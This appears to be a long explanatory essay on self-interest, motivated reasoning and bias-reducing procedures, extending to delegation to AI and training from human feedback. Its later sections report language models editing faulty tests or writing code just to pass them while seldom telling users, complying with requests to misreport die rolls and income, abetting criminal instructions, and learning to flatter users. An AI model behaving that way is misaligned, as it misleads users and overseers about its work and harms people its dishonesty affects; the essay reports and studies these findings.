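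A subjectivist might answer that theories based on corrected desires give more plausible results. Enoch replies that this only shows she has adjusted the theory to fit answers she already believed. She might also point out that people try to imagine an option fully before deciding whether it is good for them. Enoch thinks they do this because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that there is an independent answer to discover. He concedes that she is better placed if she openly proposes to revise the ordinary idea of value.

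Sobel replies that the subjectivist is trying to get the facts about the option right. Someone running a careful taste test of ice cream might have people cleanse their palates between samples and vary the order of the flavours. These precautions give each taster an accurate impression of every flavour without assuming that she ought to like any particular one. A woman who wants to marry her sweetheart because she wrongly imagines they would be happy in a sense wants a different marriage from the one she would get. Correcting her picture of that marriage shows whether she wants it.

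This is a good answer, but Enoch pressed his challenge again in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that subjectivism itself requires some idealisation, but that critics and defenders have both overlooked how much the roles of idealisation can differ. Sobel also considers the objection that the taster wanted an enjoyable flavour all along, so the test corrects only her choice of means. He answers that Enoch doesn't rely on the distinction between means and ends. That reply works against Enoch, but anyone asking whether people's ends can be mistaken still needs the distinction.

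Sobel's rationale also justifies only some corrections. It supports correcting a false picture of what a pleasure would be like, because a desire that depends on a false picture is not for the pleasure as it really is. It doesn't support removing self-interest. If the official knows exactly what her bribes buy and how they harm the town, she wants them as they really are. An objector can still say that an official's judgement should be guided by the town's good, but that standard comes from her role rather than her desires.

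### Filtering preferences in economics

Economists face a similar problem when judging policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences. The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi distinguished the manifest preferences people show in their behaviour from their true preferences. Someone's true preferences are those she would have if she knew the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a suitable state of mind for choosing. Harsanyi then excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice.

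Without that exclusion, a large enough crowd could justify almost anything. If 50,000 spectators each gain one unit of satisfaction from watching a man suffer, and he loses 10,000 units, the total favours making him suffer. Harsanyi argued that utilitarians care about satisfying people's preferences out of goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another.

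In his 1986 essay "Laundering Preferences", the political theorist Robert Goodin defended ignoring some of people's preferences, partly because people may want this themselves. For example, a smoker who wishes she didn't want cigarettes may feel that a government respects her more if it disregards her craving.

Harsanyi's filter removes Caligula's cruelty but probably not the official's greed, since she doesn't wish the residents harm. Her wish for money would count as much as anyone else's, and the bribes should stop only because the residents lose more than she gains. The filter also requires somebody to distinguish malice from a fair complaint. A resident who wants the official to lose her second house may be envious or may want justice, and may not know which.

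When behavioural economists try to correct people's preferences, they more often try to remove mistakes than malice. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticises this practice. It describes an experiment in which students who had just received a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12 when asked about selling it, while others, who were choosing between a mug and money, valued it at $3.12. Having received the mug a moment earlier is a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly. But the inconsistency doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low, and choices alone cannot separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it.

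Preference purification is the attempt to work out what someone would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited intelligence and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues argue that it assumes an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences, inside a shell of human psychology that distorts those preferences. They find no psychological theory that supports this assumption.

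To show what is wrong with it, they imagine an ordinary man called Joe in a cafeteria, who picks whichever of cake or fruit is more prominent on the counter. SuperReasoner is like Joe but has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and all published information. He knows how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake. Those facts may not settle how he should weigh health against enjoyment. If they don't, he makes no error in reasoning when he takes whichever is more prominent, as Joe does. The cafeteria's manager would then be looking for a preference that Joe doesn't have.

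The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends a form of purification, replied that purification doesn't need an inner agent. He imagines a woman who cares about her health, sometimes binges on sugar and regrets it immediately. Her concern for her health, her regret and her knowledge of what sugar does are enough to show that she would choose fruit if she were fully rational. Infante and colleagues acknowledge in their reply, *'On the Econ within'*, that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they attack.

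Both sides seem to be right about their own examples. The woman's other attitudes show which of her choices is the mistake, while Joe may have no attitude that settles the matter. Infante and colleagues themselves accept that people make a mistake when a complicated tariff leads them to pay more for the same electricity. Those people clearly want to pay less, and their mistake is about how to do so. Purification becomes less reliable when people have to weigh one goal against another.

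Unlike Joe and the woman who binges on sugar, the unrepentant official has been consistent. She has taken the money every time for twenty years, however the developer presented it, and has never regretted it. An economist who looked for mistakes in inconsistent choices would find none in hers, and would find more to correct in her junior colleague, who refused bribes for years and then took one.

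## Procedures that reduce distortion

A town can change the conditions under which the unrepentant official judges, or give the decision to someone else, without working out what she would want if she were fully informed. Such procedures don't require a theory of ideal desire, but someone still has to decide which influences to keep out.

### Judging before learning one's stake

One procedure, meant to prevent motivated reasoning, is to have people assess their options before they learn what they stand to gain. It worked in *Bribing the Self*, where advisers gave better advice if they learned about a commission after assessing the options. In *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023) tested the procedure in another game and also studied whether people want it.

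In one experiment, advisers recommended one of two products to a client who knew almost nothing about either. Each product was an urn of five balls, and the client earned the value of a ball drawn at random. Product A had three balls worth $2 and two worth nothing, so its expected payoff was $1.20. Product B was equally likely to be good, with four $2 balls, or bad, with two. Its expected payoff was also $1.20 until the adviser saw a ball drawn from it.

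Good urns produce a $2 ball 80% of the time and bad ones 40% of the time. After a $2 ball, the chance that B is good is therefore 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4), or two-thirds, and its expected payoff is about $1.33. After a worthless ball, the chance is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.6), or one-quarter, and the expected payoff is $1. So the ball showed which product was better for the client. Each adviser also earned 15 cents for recommending a particular product, and in about 70% of cases that product was the worse one for the client.

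Of the advisers with this conflict of interest, 79% recommended the product that paid them if they learned about the commission before seeing the ball, compared with 62% if they saw the ball first. Showing both at once had much the same effect as showing the commission first. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia suggest that people pay more attention to what they see first, and advisers who don't yet know which ball to hope for have no motive to ignore the one they see.

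Even when they saw the ball first, most advisers still recommended the product that paid them a commission. Some may have preferred product A, which 16% recommended even when the ball and the commission both favoured B. But others presumably knew their advice was biased, and changing the order does little to prevent that.

### Who chooses to see the evidence first

In the main experiment, advisers chose which of two pieces of information to see first. Some had to give up 5 cents, a third of their commission, to see them in one of the two orders.

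| Advisers | Chose the evidence first | Chose the commission first |
|---|---|---|
| Finance and legal professionals, free choice | 55% | 45% |
| General online sample, free choice | 45% | 55% |
| General sample, evidence first cost 5 cents | 30% | 70% |
| General sample, commission first cost 5 cents | 59% | 41% |

Thirty percent of advisers paid to limit their own bias by seeing the evidence before their commission, while 41% paid to see the commission first, which made bias easier. Curiosity probably explains little of the 41%, because only 13% paid to see the commission first when it was only one cent. Advisers who wanted the evidence first also behaved less selfishly in a separate task. In another task, 55% of them chose not to learn their commission until they had given their advice, compared with just under a third of the others.

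The researchers gave advisers their preferred order only three-quarters of the time, which let them separate the effect of the order from differences between the people who chose it. Among advisers who got their preferred order, those who had chosen to see the commission first were about 20 percentage points more likely to recommend the product that paid them than those who had chosen to see it later. There was no difference among advisers who got the opposite order. Those who had tried to protect themselves from temptation, but saw the commission first anyway, behaved much like those who had wanted to see it first and could not.

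Advisers who chose to see the commission first were about 10 percentage points more likely to give self-serving advice when they were shown it first than when they were not. This seems close to deliberate self-deception, which some philosophers have doubted is possible because a person would see through her own plan.

The people who most need this safeguard are therefore likely to decline it, so a town would do better to require it than to make it optional. The council could have officials compare building a clinic with building a square before anyone has proposed a site. This would help an official who might later learn that the square would be next to her house, but not one who already knows that the only possible site is beside the river.

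### Declaring an interest

An official who can't set aside her interest in her own house can still disclose it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all policies on conflicts of interest rely on disclosure. Disclosure is supposed to help the official's audience allow for her bias, even though the bias remains. For example, a council can discount an endorsement once it knows that the adviser stands to gain.

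In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that people generally discounted biased advice too little, even when they knew about the adviser's conflict of interest. Disclosing the conflict could also make the advice worse. Advisers who had given a warning felt freer to exaggerate, and they had a reason to if they expected their clients to discount what they said.

Suppose a jar holds $18 in coins, and an adviser earns more if his client guesses high. If he doesn't disclose this, he says $20, and she believes him. If he does disclose it, he says $24, and she takes off $2 to be safe and guesses $22. Her guess is then $4 too high instead of $2, even though she knows about his interest.

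A follow-up study, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), tested both explanations for why advisers give worse advice after disclosing a conflict of interest: moral licence and strategic exaggeration. Other experiments have been more favourable to disclosure, and suggest that feedback, sanctions and social norms can limit the damage. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy) reports that when agents have reputations to protect, compulsory disclosure can make matters worse, and may be unnecessary where they compete for clients.

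Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the experiments favouring disclosure are often unrealistic, because disclosure works best in a laboratory that makes it obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain helped to start this line of research, so he isn't neutral, but the objection is a good one. The official with the house by the river isn't lying. Her colleagues may hear about the house, see that she is sincere, and conclude that it didn't affect her judgement.

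Disclosure is probably even less useful for judgements about ends. A client can eventually count the coins and learn how far to trust her adviser, but a council has no similar way to check how much a square was worth. Other people can still use a public record of who owns what to see when an official should not be making the decision.

### Imagining that one could be anybody

People can also try to reason as if they did not know their own interests. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they would be rich or poor, healthy or ill. They could not favour themselves, because they would not know which principles would benefit them. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* draws on this idea and on research about people who deliberately avoid information. An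 adviser can really be ignorant of her commission, but almost anyone who uses Rawls's veil has to pretend not to know their own interests.

*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. Some participants first imagined having an equal chance of being each person in a dilemma and said what they would want for themselves. They then judged the dilemma in its ordinary form. In one case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a man off a footbridge into its path. A person who could be any of the six has a five-in-six chance of surviving if someone pushes and a one-in-six chance if nobody does. Participants who had considered those odds were more likely to approve of pushing than those who had not.

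The veil also affected real donations. According to Marketplace's *want to be fair try ignorance* (2020), American participants could give $200 to cure two people of blindness in India or one in the United States. Those behind the veil first imagined having a two-in-three chance of being one of the patients in India, and then more often gave to the Indian charity.

Any exercise in probability or seeing things from someone else's position might have had this effect. Huang and colleagues tested this with a dilemma in which a self-driving car must kill either its passenger or nine pedestrians. One group imagined having an equal chance of being each person. A comparison group imagined a nine-in-ten chance of being the passenger, which required similar arithmetic but wasn't impartial. The comparison group was less willing to sacrifice the passenger. But the unequal odds may have pushed that group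 towards saving the passenger, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap the veil itself produced.

The clearest evidence on self-interest comes from a later experiment that used the same two-step method during the coronavirus pandemic. Participants considered a hospital with one ventilator left, a 65-year-old patient who had arrived first and a 25-year-old who had arrived moments later. Without the veil, 33% of participants aged 60 or over thought it acceptable to give the ventilator to the younger patient. After reasoning behind the veil, 62% did, and participants' ages no longer made a detectable difference to their answers. Only 110 participants were 60 or over, so the size of the change is uncertain.

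### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

Rawls used the veil to choose general principles, and *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) used it the same way. In five online experiments with 2,508 participants, each person joined a group of four whose members harvested trees for money, some on dense fields and some on sparse ones. The participant chose whether an AI assistant should follow the principle of helping the most disadvantaged players or that of collecting as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players on the densest fields. Only some participants knew their own field when they chose.

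| Experiment | Participants recruited | How much the veil multiplied the odds of choosing to help the worst-off |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 239 | 9.3 |
| Larger repeat | 890 | 2.6 |
| Game played in real time | 891 | 2.2 |
| Participants knew the other players were bots | 253 | 4.5 |
| Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | 235 | No clear effect |

If half the people who knew their field chose to help the worst-off, multiplying the odds by 2.6 would raise the share to about 72%. The estimates from the smaller experiments are very uncertain.

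After the game, Weidinger and colleagues moved participants to a random field and asked what they would choose in a further, hypothetical round. In the larger repeat, among participants who had chosen to help the worst-off and would now gain by switching, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. Among those who had chosen to collect the most trees and would now gain by switching, 29% of the veil group and 33% of the others kept their choice, so the veil didn't make people loyal to principles in general.

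Weidinger and colleagues attribute the effect to participants thinking about fairness. In the first experiment, mentioning fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. But participants explained their choices afterwards, and someone who has just chosen to help the worst-off will naturally mention fairness. Also, if the veil worked only by removing self-interest, it should have worked in the experiment with plain labels, where bar charts still showed who would gain from each principle. The words "most disadvantaged" may have contributed to the effect, although a small experiment could also have missed a real effect.

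### Impartial but mistaken

In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue that the veil experiments support consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Someone who thinks it wrong to use a man's body to stop a trolley can reply that she is already impartial, because she would forbid pushing him no matter who he was or who she was. The experimenters ask participants only what they would want for themselves given their chances of survival, so the exercise leaves out her reason for objecting.

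Impartial people can also disagree about how to weigh the risk of ending up badly off. The economist John Harsanyi thought that people behind a veil would maximise the total, while Rawls thought they would protect the worst-off. In the experiments, Huang's participants moved towards the greater total, and Weidinger's gave up trees to help players who had few. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* traces Rawls's principles to pessimism and an aversion to risk and ambiguity. A person who forgets her income still has those traits, along with any prejudice that everyone in her society shares.

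Somebody must also decide who might be behind the veil. If the official imagines being any resident of the town, she may treat all of them fairly but still ignore a downstream village that the new square will flood. Weidinger and colleagues accept that their evidence can inform the choice of principles for AI but can't settle it.

### Discussion in mixed groups

Discussion can reduce distortion by adding information rather than hiding it. If Kunda is right that people who want to believe something need a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, someone thinking alone has to imagine that observer and may imagine one who is easily persuaded. In a mixed group, people with other interests can tell her what she has left out.

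A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people, then surveys them again after they have read briefing papers, taken part in moderated discussions and had a chance to question experts. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that American voters who took part in one changed their opinions considerably compared with a control group.

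These changes show that people's opinions were less fixed than they looked, but not that the new opinions were better. Whoever writes the briefing papers also has a lot of influence, and participants can still adopt one another's mistakes.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) used an AI system as a mediator. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. The system drafted several possible group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and chose one likely to win broad support. Members criticised the chosen statement, and the system revised it. Members' views often converged afterwards. The researchers found similar results in an online citizens' assembly whose members resembled the British population.

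The system looks for a statement that the group will endorse. This should help people who misunderstand one another or have overlooked a compromise. But if everyone in the group owns a house by the river, the system may only give them a clearer case for the square.

### Stepping aside and dividing power

Recusal, or withdrawing from a decision in which one has a stake, doesn't require anyone to detect a bias. If the land register shows that an official owns a house by the river, a rule can exclude her from decisions that affect the house on that ground alone, whether she is honest, greedy or self-deceived. The rule should not let her choose whether to withdraw, because she would sincerely say that the house hadn't influenced her.

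People with a stake in a decision often know the most about it, as the unemployed man does about his benefit, so excluding them loses useful knowledge. A council can keep much of that knowledge by letting them give evidence but not vote. Recusal helps less when everyone has a stake, as with taxes, or when the official's replacement has come to love squares in the same way she did.

Separation of powers prevents some self-interested decisions by requiring the agreement of people whose interests differ. James Madison argued in *The Federalist* (1788) that neither the governed nor their governors are angels, so each branch of government needs both the means and a personal motive to resist the others. This uses self-interest as a safeguard, so it doesn't depend on finding impartial officials.

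The invented advisers from the town council show why this can work. If the council follows either the neutral or the interested one at random, 61% of the proposals it adopts will be good, assuming as before that half of all proposals are. Suppose it instead requires both to endorse a proposal, and they make their mistakes independently:

- good proposals adopted: 0.95 (interested adviser) × 0.80 (neutral adviser) = 76%
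- bad proposals adopted: 0.80 (interested adviser) × 0.30 (neutral adviser) = 24%

Now 76% of the adopted proposals are good, and the council didn't have to learn who was biased. If it had found the neutral adviser and followed her alone, the figure would have been 73%. However, if the two advisers shared an interest, they would tend to endorse the same bad proposals, and requiring the second signature would help much less.

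Requiring agreement also makes the default outcome more likely. In the example, the council rejects 24% of good proposals, compared with 12.5% if it follows one adviser chosen at random. This may be acceptable when a bad decision would be hard to undo. It is harder to justify in a town with no clinic, where residents keep waiting for a doctor while two committees reject each other's plans.

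## Giving an AI system a goal

The official could avoid the two committees by asking an AI system how to spend the town's million pounds. This would be delegation, which means giving another agent a task with more or less freedom over how to do it. If she types "make the town livelier", the system will probably suggest a square, and she won't have to say that she prefers a square to a clinic. Giving instructions this way may change what people ask for. Most experiments on this have tested honesty, because it is easier to check whether people lied than whether they wanted the right thing.

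### Ten rolls of a die

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments, most of them based on a game like the one that Gächter and Schulz used in 23 countries. Participants saw ten rolls of a die, reported each number, and earned one cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who claimed ten sixes earned 60. The rolls appeared on a computer screen, so the researchers could tell who had lied. People tend to be more honest in this version than when they roll a die in private.

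In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for each number, such as reporting a 6 after a 2. Others chose whether the program would learn from an honest set of past reports, a somewhat inflated set or one that was all sixes. The rest set a seven-point dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to use the program. About half did, and they behaved much like those given no choice.

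| How participants reported | Honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number | about 75% |
| Chose past reports for the program to learn from | about 50% |
| Set the dial | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as cheats. Someone who writes a rule has to spell out the lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the program. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's interview *Tempted to cheat?*, Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, compares this to telling someone to "minimize my tax burden" and looking the other way. The researchers say that delegation creates moral distance between people and what is done for them. The advisers who knew their commission before they judged the investments deceived themselves in a similar way.

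People also put moral distance between themselves and their actions without AI. Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, describe an earlier experiment in which participants chose other people to decide how much to give away on their behalf, and tended to choose those who would give the least. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) found that observers may judge someone who delegated a task more leniently for a bad outcome if the task went to a machine rather than a person, although the participants who delegated did not exploit this.

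### What the dial measured

People who wrote rules were less honest than people who reported the rolls themselves, which Köbis and colleagues had not expected. Vague goals can't explain this difference, because anyone who wrote a dishonest rule had to spell out the lie in full. Perhaps handing over the reporting distances people somewhat from the lie, however explicit their instructions are. Or people may find it easier to write a dishonest rule in advance than to look at a 1 and report a 6.

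The figure for the dial also depends on how the researchers counted cheats. They treated only one of the seven settings as honest, so setting the dial at random would have counted as cheating 86% of the time, almost exactly the share they found. But participants were not choosing at random. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial cheated as much as possible, whereas chance would give one in six. The main results also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of counting cheats.

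A more serious doubt is whether participants thought they were doing anything wrong. The experimenters had put "maximize profit" on the dial, and someone in a paid experiment might reasonably have taken it as permission. Köbis and colleagues tried changing the labels to "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit" and got similar results, so the effect doesn't depend on the exact words. But the new labels still made profit sound like a legitimate aim and no longer mentioned accuracy, so participants may still have thought they were doing nothing wrong.

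*Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation* (Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues, 2025) reports a better test, with 788 people and the same kind of dial. Half the participants saw the original labels, and half saw "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating". A separately chosen half could also preview what the program would report at each setting. If people cheat because they don't know exactly what the program will do, the preview should have made them more honest.

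| Condition | Chose the honest setting | Chose the midpoint | Chose the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels "accuracy" and "profit" | 11% | 20% | 31% |
| Labels "honesty" and "cheating" | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| No preview | 22% | 19% | 24% |
| Preview | 20% | 21% | 27% |

The preview made no detectable difference to cheating, and the labels mattered much more. Participants did use the preview. Those who had it looked at seven or eight settings on average, compared with about three among those without it. So uncertainty about what the program would do doesn't seem to explain the cheating.

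One explanation is that people thought profit was a permitted aim until they saw the label "cheating". In that case, many of the participants whom Köbis and colleagues counted as dishonest did not knowingly cheat. Another is that people knew all along that pursuing profit meant cheating, but found this harder to ignore when they saw the word. This would fit Kunda's account, since people can use "profit" as a respectable description of what they want to do.

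Engelmann and colleagues had told everyone that the player's task was to report the rolls shown on the screen, and people with the preview could see the program change them. Both facts favour the second explanation. But giving people a dial for changing the numbers arguably changed the task. A fifth of the participants with the blunter labels chose "maximize cheating", and some of them may have thought that every setting on the dial was allowed. So although only 15% asked for full accuracy when the interface offered them profit, the share who would knowingly lie is probably smaller than the remaining 85%.

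People also show little sign of looking for this excuse. Köbis and colleagues predicted that more participants would delegate when they could use the dial or past reports than when they had to write rules, but about half delegated in each case. In later studies, 74% of participants said they would rather do similar tasks themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated.

### Instructions in words

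People usually instruct today's AI systems in ordinary language rather than with a dial. In a third study, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 participants to write instructions for reporting the die rolls, once for a person and once for a chatbot. Participants said they intended about 25% of the instructions to ask for cheating, while independent raters judged that 40% did. Participants did not clearly ask for more cheating from the chatbot than from the person, although writing both sets may have encouraged them to be consistent.

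The researchers repeated the study with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers. They had to declare their earnings, and 35% of what they declared went to the Red Cross. Excluding suspected bots and people whose instructions made no sense left 695 participants. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a person to declare 85.0%. The difference was statistically significant but small, and raters who read the instructions did not notice it.

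These results don't support the broad claim that people ask machines for much worse things than they ask of other people. Delegating to machines can even make people behave better, as Fernández Domingos and colleagues found in a game where group members risk losing their money unless they contribute enough of it to a common fund. Having to choose a plan in advance may have helped.

### Whether the agent complies

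Asking an agent to lie works only if the agent complies. Köbis and colleagues paid other participants to carry out the written instructions, and paid them more the closer they came to what the writer wanted, so refusing to cheat cost them money. The researchers gave the same instructions to GPT-4, a large language model made by OpenAI. Large language models, the basis of most chatbots, are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce text in reply.

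| Request for full cheating | People complied fully | GPT-4 complied fully |
|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Tax | 26% | 61% |

Köbis and colleagues report that people and GPT-4 both declared the full income in 35% of cases in the tax game. The gap between them arose because people declared part of the income in 39% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in only 4%. Many people apparently compromised between following the request and reporting honestly.

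In another test with die rolls, GPT-4, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98% of requests for full cheating, and Meta's Llama 3.3 complied with 79%. The researchers tried to reduce the cheating by adding one of three messages: a general reminder about fairness, a statement that misreporting the rolls was dishonest, or a ban on misreporting them. They put the message either in the background instructions that a company gives a model or at the end of the user's request.

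The ban worked best at the end of the request. GPT-4 mostly became honest with any of the messages, but the three newer models still usually cheated unless the ban came last. Nobody who wants to cheat will add such a ban to her own request. A company could add it automatically, but only if it knew in advance what kind of cheating to forbid.

### Newer models

These tests date from 2023 and 2024, and newer systems have replaced the models they used, so the compliance rates describe older systems. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the tests on models from 2025 and 2026. The closest recent evidence is mixed. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) reports that AI agents may follow and abet criminal instructions, which suggests that the problem persists in newer models. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that reasoning before answering made several openly available models more honest in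 moral dilemmas. That is encouraging because many newer systems reason before answering, but a model that chooses honesty in a dilemma might still carry out a user's dishonest request.

Newer models can also cheat when nobody has asked them to. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), researchers gave models programming tasks that they could not complete honestly because a test of the finished code was wrong. Some models edited the test or wrote code just to pass it. Three of the models cheated 264 times and clearly explained the problem to the user in only 72 of those cases. Pressure raised the odds of cheating by an estimated 76%, although the true effect could be close to zero.

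A user can set an honest goal and still get a dishonest result, which makes it harder to tell who is to blame. Rahwan points out that a record of someone typing "maximize my profit" doesn't show whether she was hinting at fraud. An honest user may find it hard to prove that she never meant the system to cheat, and a dishonest user can claim the same.

### Honest requests for the wrong end

The die-roll studies provide little direct evidence about how people judge ends. Participants knew what the correct report was and could gain a few cents by giving a different one. The dial comes closer, because participants who set it had to weigh accuracy against profit. Their settings suggest that most people will give up some accuracy for profit, whereas the reports people made themselves suggest that nearly everyone puts accuracy first. The researchers randomly assigned people to set the dial or make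 their own reports, so the groups' values should have been much the same. The goal someone gives a machine may therefore be a poor guide to what she thinks is worth wanting.

The experiments don't show whether years of delegation would change anyone's ends. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) describes one way that delegation could change a population's values without changing any individual's mind. In its mathematical model, AI agents that act morally affect how well people with different preferences fare, which changes how common those preferences become. As the title suggests, this can reduce the demand for moral AI. The experiments provide no evidence for or against this theoretical possibility.

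Banning dishonesty or labelling it frankly works only when people can agree on what counts as dishonest. Reporting a 6 after rolling a 1 is plainly a lie, but the official isn't lying when she asks for a livelier town, even if her house by the river is the reason she finds the idea so attractive. A ban on misreporting would not stop an AI system from planning the square, and she could truthfully say she had asked for nothing improper. If the council made her state what the town would give up, as in "build a square instead of a clinic", she might still send the request because she sincerely believes the square is better. A clerk given the same request might ask her about the clinic or quietly leave room for one in the plans, much as the human agents in the tax game often complied only partly.

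## Teaching AI systems from human choices and approval

How a developer trains an AI system largely determines whether it asks the official about the clinic or just plans the square. Developers can't write a rule for every request, so they teach systems partly from what people choose and approve of. A system taught this way can pick up the distortions in people's choices as well as their good sense.

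### From comparisons to an assistant

A language model that has only learned to predict text can continue a document, but it isn't yet much use as an assistant. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, describe the most common way of turning it into one, reinforcement learning from human feedback. It has three steps:

1. People read two answers to the same request and say which they prefer.
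2. A second model, called a reward model or preference model, learns to score answers so that the scores predict people's preferences.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the language model more likely to produce answers that score well.

In the usual version of the second step, the scores predict preferences by this formula:

chance that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

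Here e is about 2.718. If the two answers have equal scores, the chance is 50%. If A scores one point more than B, it is 73%.

Suppose two answers to the official are equally accurate, but 60% of people prefer the one that compliments her plan. The reward model will learn to score that answer about 0.4 points higher. The language model scores best by complimenting her every time, not 60% of the time. A slight preference among the people who compare answers can therefore become consistent behaviour in the assistant. Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, and they combine several kinds of score, so the effect may be less extreme.

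Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?* that developers often also train models on text generated from written principles, but human feedback still plays a central role.

### What a rating leaves out

A comparison shows which answer someone preferred but not why. Someone who prefers an answer because it is correct gives the reward model the same information as someone who prefers it because it is flattering. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that a comparison also doesn't show how strong the preference was, or whether the person was thinking of her own tastes or of the public good.

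Self-interest is most likely to distort ratings when people rate answers about their own affairs. The official with the house by the river would probably rate an answer in favour of the square as better argued, and sincerely believe it. A paid rater who reads her question has no house there, so he should be less biased, but he also knows less about the town.

Pleasure can distort ratings because people usually give them straight away, so an answer that is pleasant to read gets a thumbs-up before anyone has tried its advice. Clicks and viewing time are no better, since people can want things they don't much like.

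The company training an AI system decides whose ratings count and how much. If its income depends on users coming back, it has a reason to prefer measures of success that improve when the system flatters users, even if all its employees are honest. This would be institutional corruption in Dennis Thompson's sense, because the company needs users to do its proper work.

Asking more people helps only if they make different mistakes, as with votes in Condorcet's theorem. Combining their ratings into one score can also hide real disagreements. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed descriptions by 1,500 people in 75 countries of how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and most other values were each below 25%. People who wanted truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some expert opinion, and some unpopular views. The percentages are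 rough, because the answers were short and the two people sorting them agreed only moderately. But a single score for truthfulness would clearly not give everyone who asked for it what they wanted.

### One behaviour, many explanations

Even perfect records of what people do would not reveal what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagined a system that watches a person and tries to work out her preferences. They described the person in two parts. Her reward is a set of numbers for how good each action would be by her own lights in each situation. Her planner turns that reward into behaviour, and it contains all her skill, biases and weakness of will:

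behaviour = planner(reward)

The system has to infer both the planner and the reward from the behaviour alone. This is like trying to identify two numbers from their product. If the product is 12, the numbers could be 3 and 4, 2 and 6, or −3 and −4.

Suppose a developer offers the official a bribe to choose the square over the clinic, and she takes it. Each row of the table gives a reward and a planner that would produce this behaviour.

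| What she wants | Reward for taking the bribe | Reward for choosing the clinic | How she plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 1 | 0 | Always picks the highest reward |
| To avoid money | −1 | 0 | Always picks the lowest reward |
| The town's good | 0 | 1 | Picks the highest reward unless someone offers her money |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Takes bribes by reflex, whatever the rewards |

In the first row she is greedy and competent. In the second she wants the opposite but always does what is worst by her own standards. In the third she is weak-willed, and in the fourth she is more like a machine that dispenses permits.

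Watching her for longer cannot separate the first two rows. Reversing every reward and making the planner pick the lowest reward instead of the highest would leave her behaviour the same in every situation she could face. Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that the system had complete information about what the person would do in every possible situation, and it still couldn't determine which pair of planner and rewards was right. Asking her doesn't help either, because her answer is more behaviour for the system to explain.

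When several explanations fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. The first of two problems they found is that reversing both the reward and the planner adds only a few characters to the program, so a perverse official is about as simple an explanation as a greedy one.

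The simplest explanations are also useless. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, and the explanation that she wants nothing contains little more than that. A believable explanation would also specify which of her actions are mistakes, how much money it takes to tempt her and when she is most easily tempted, which makes it a longer program. A preference for short programs would therefore favour an explanation in which nothing she does is a mistake.

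Armstrong and Mindermann proved the point about reversal for any reasonable programming language. They argued less formally that believable explanations are complicated. For example, they pointed out that people in different cultures disagree about what is irrational, and that nobody has found a simple formula for separating people's wants from their errors.

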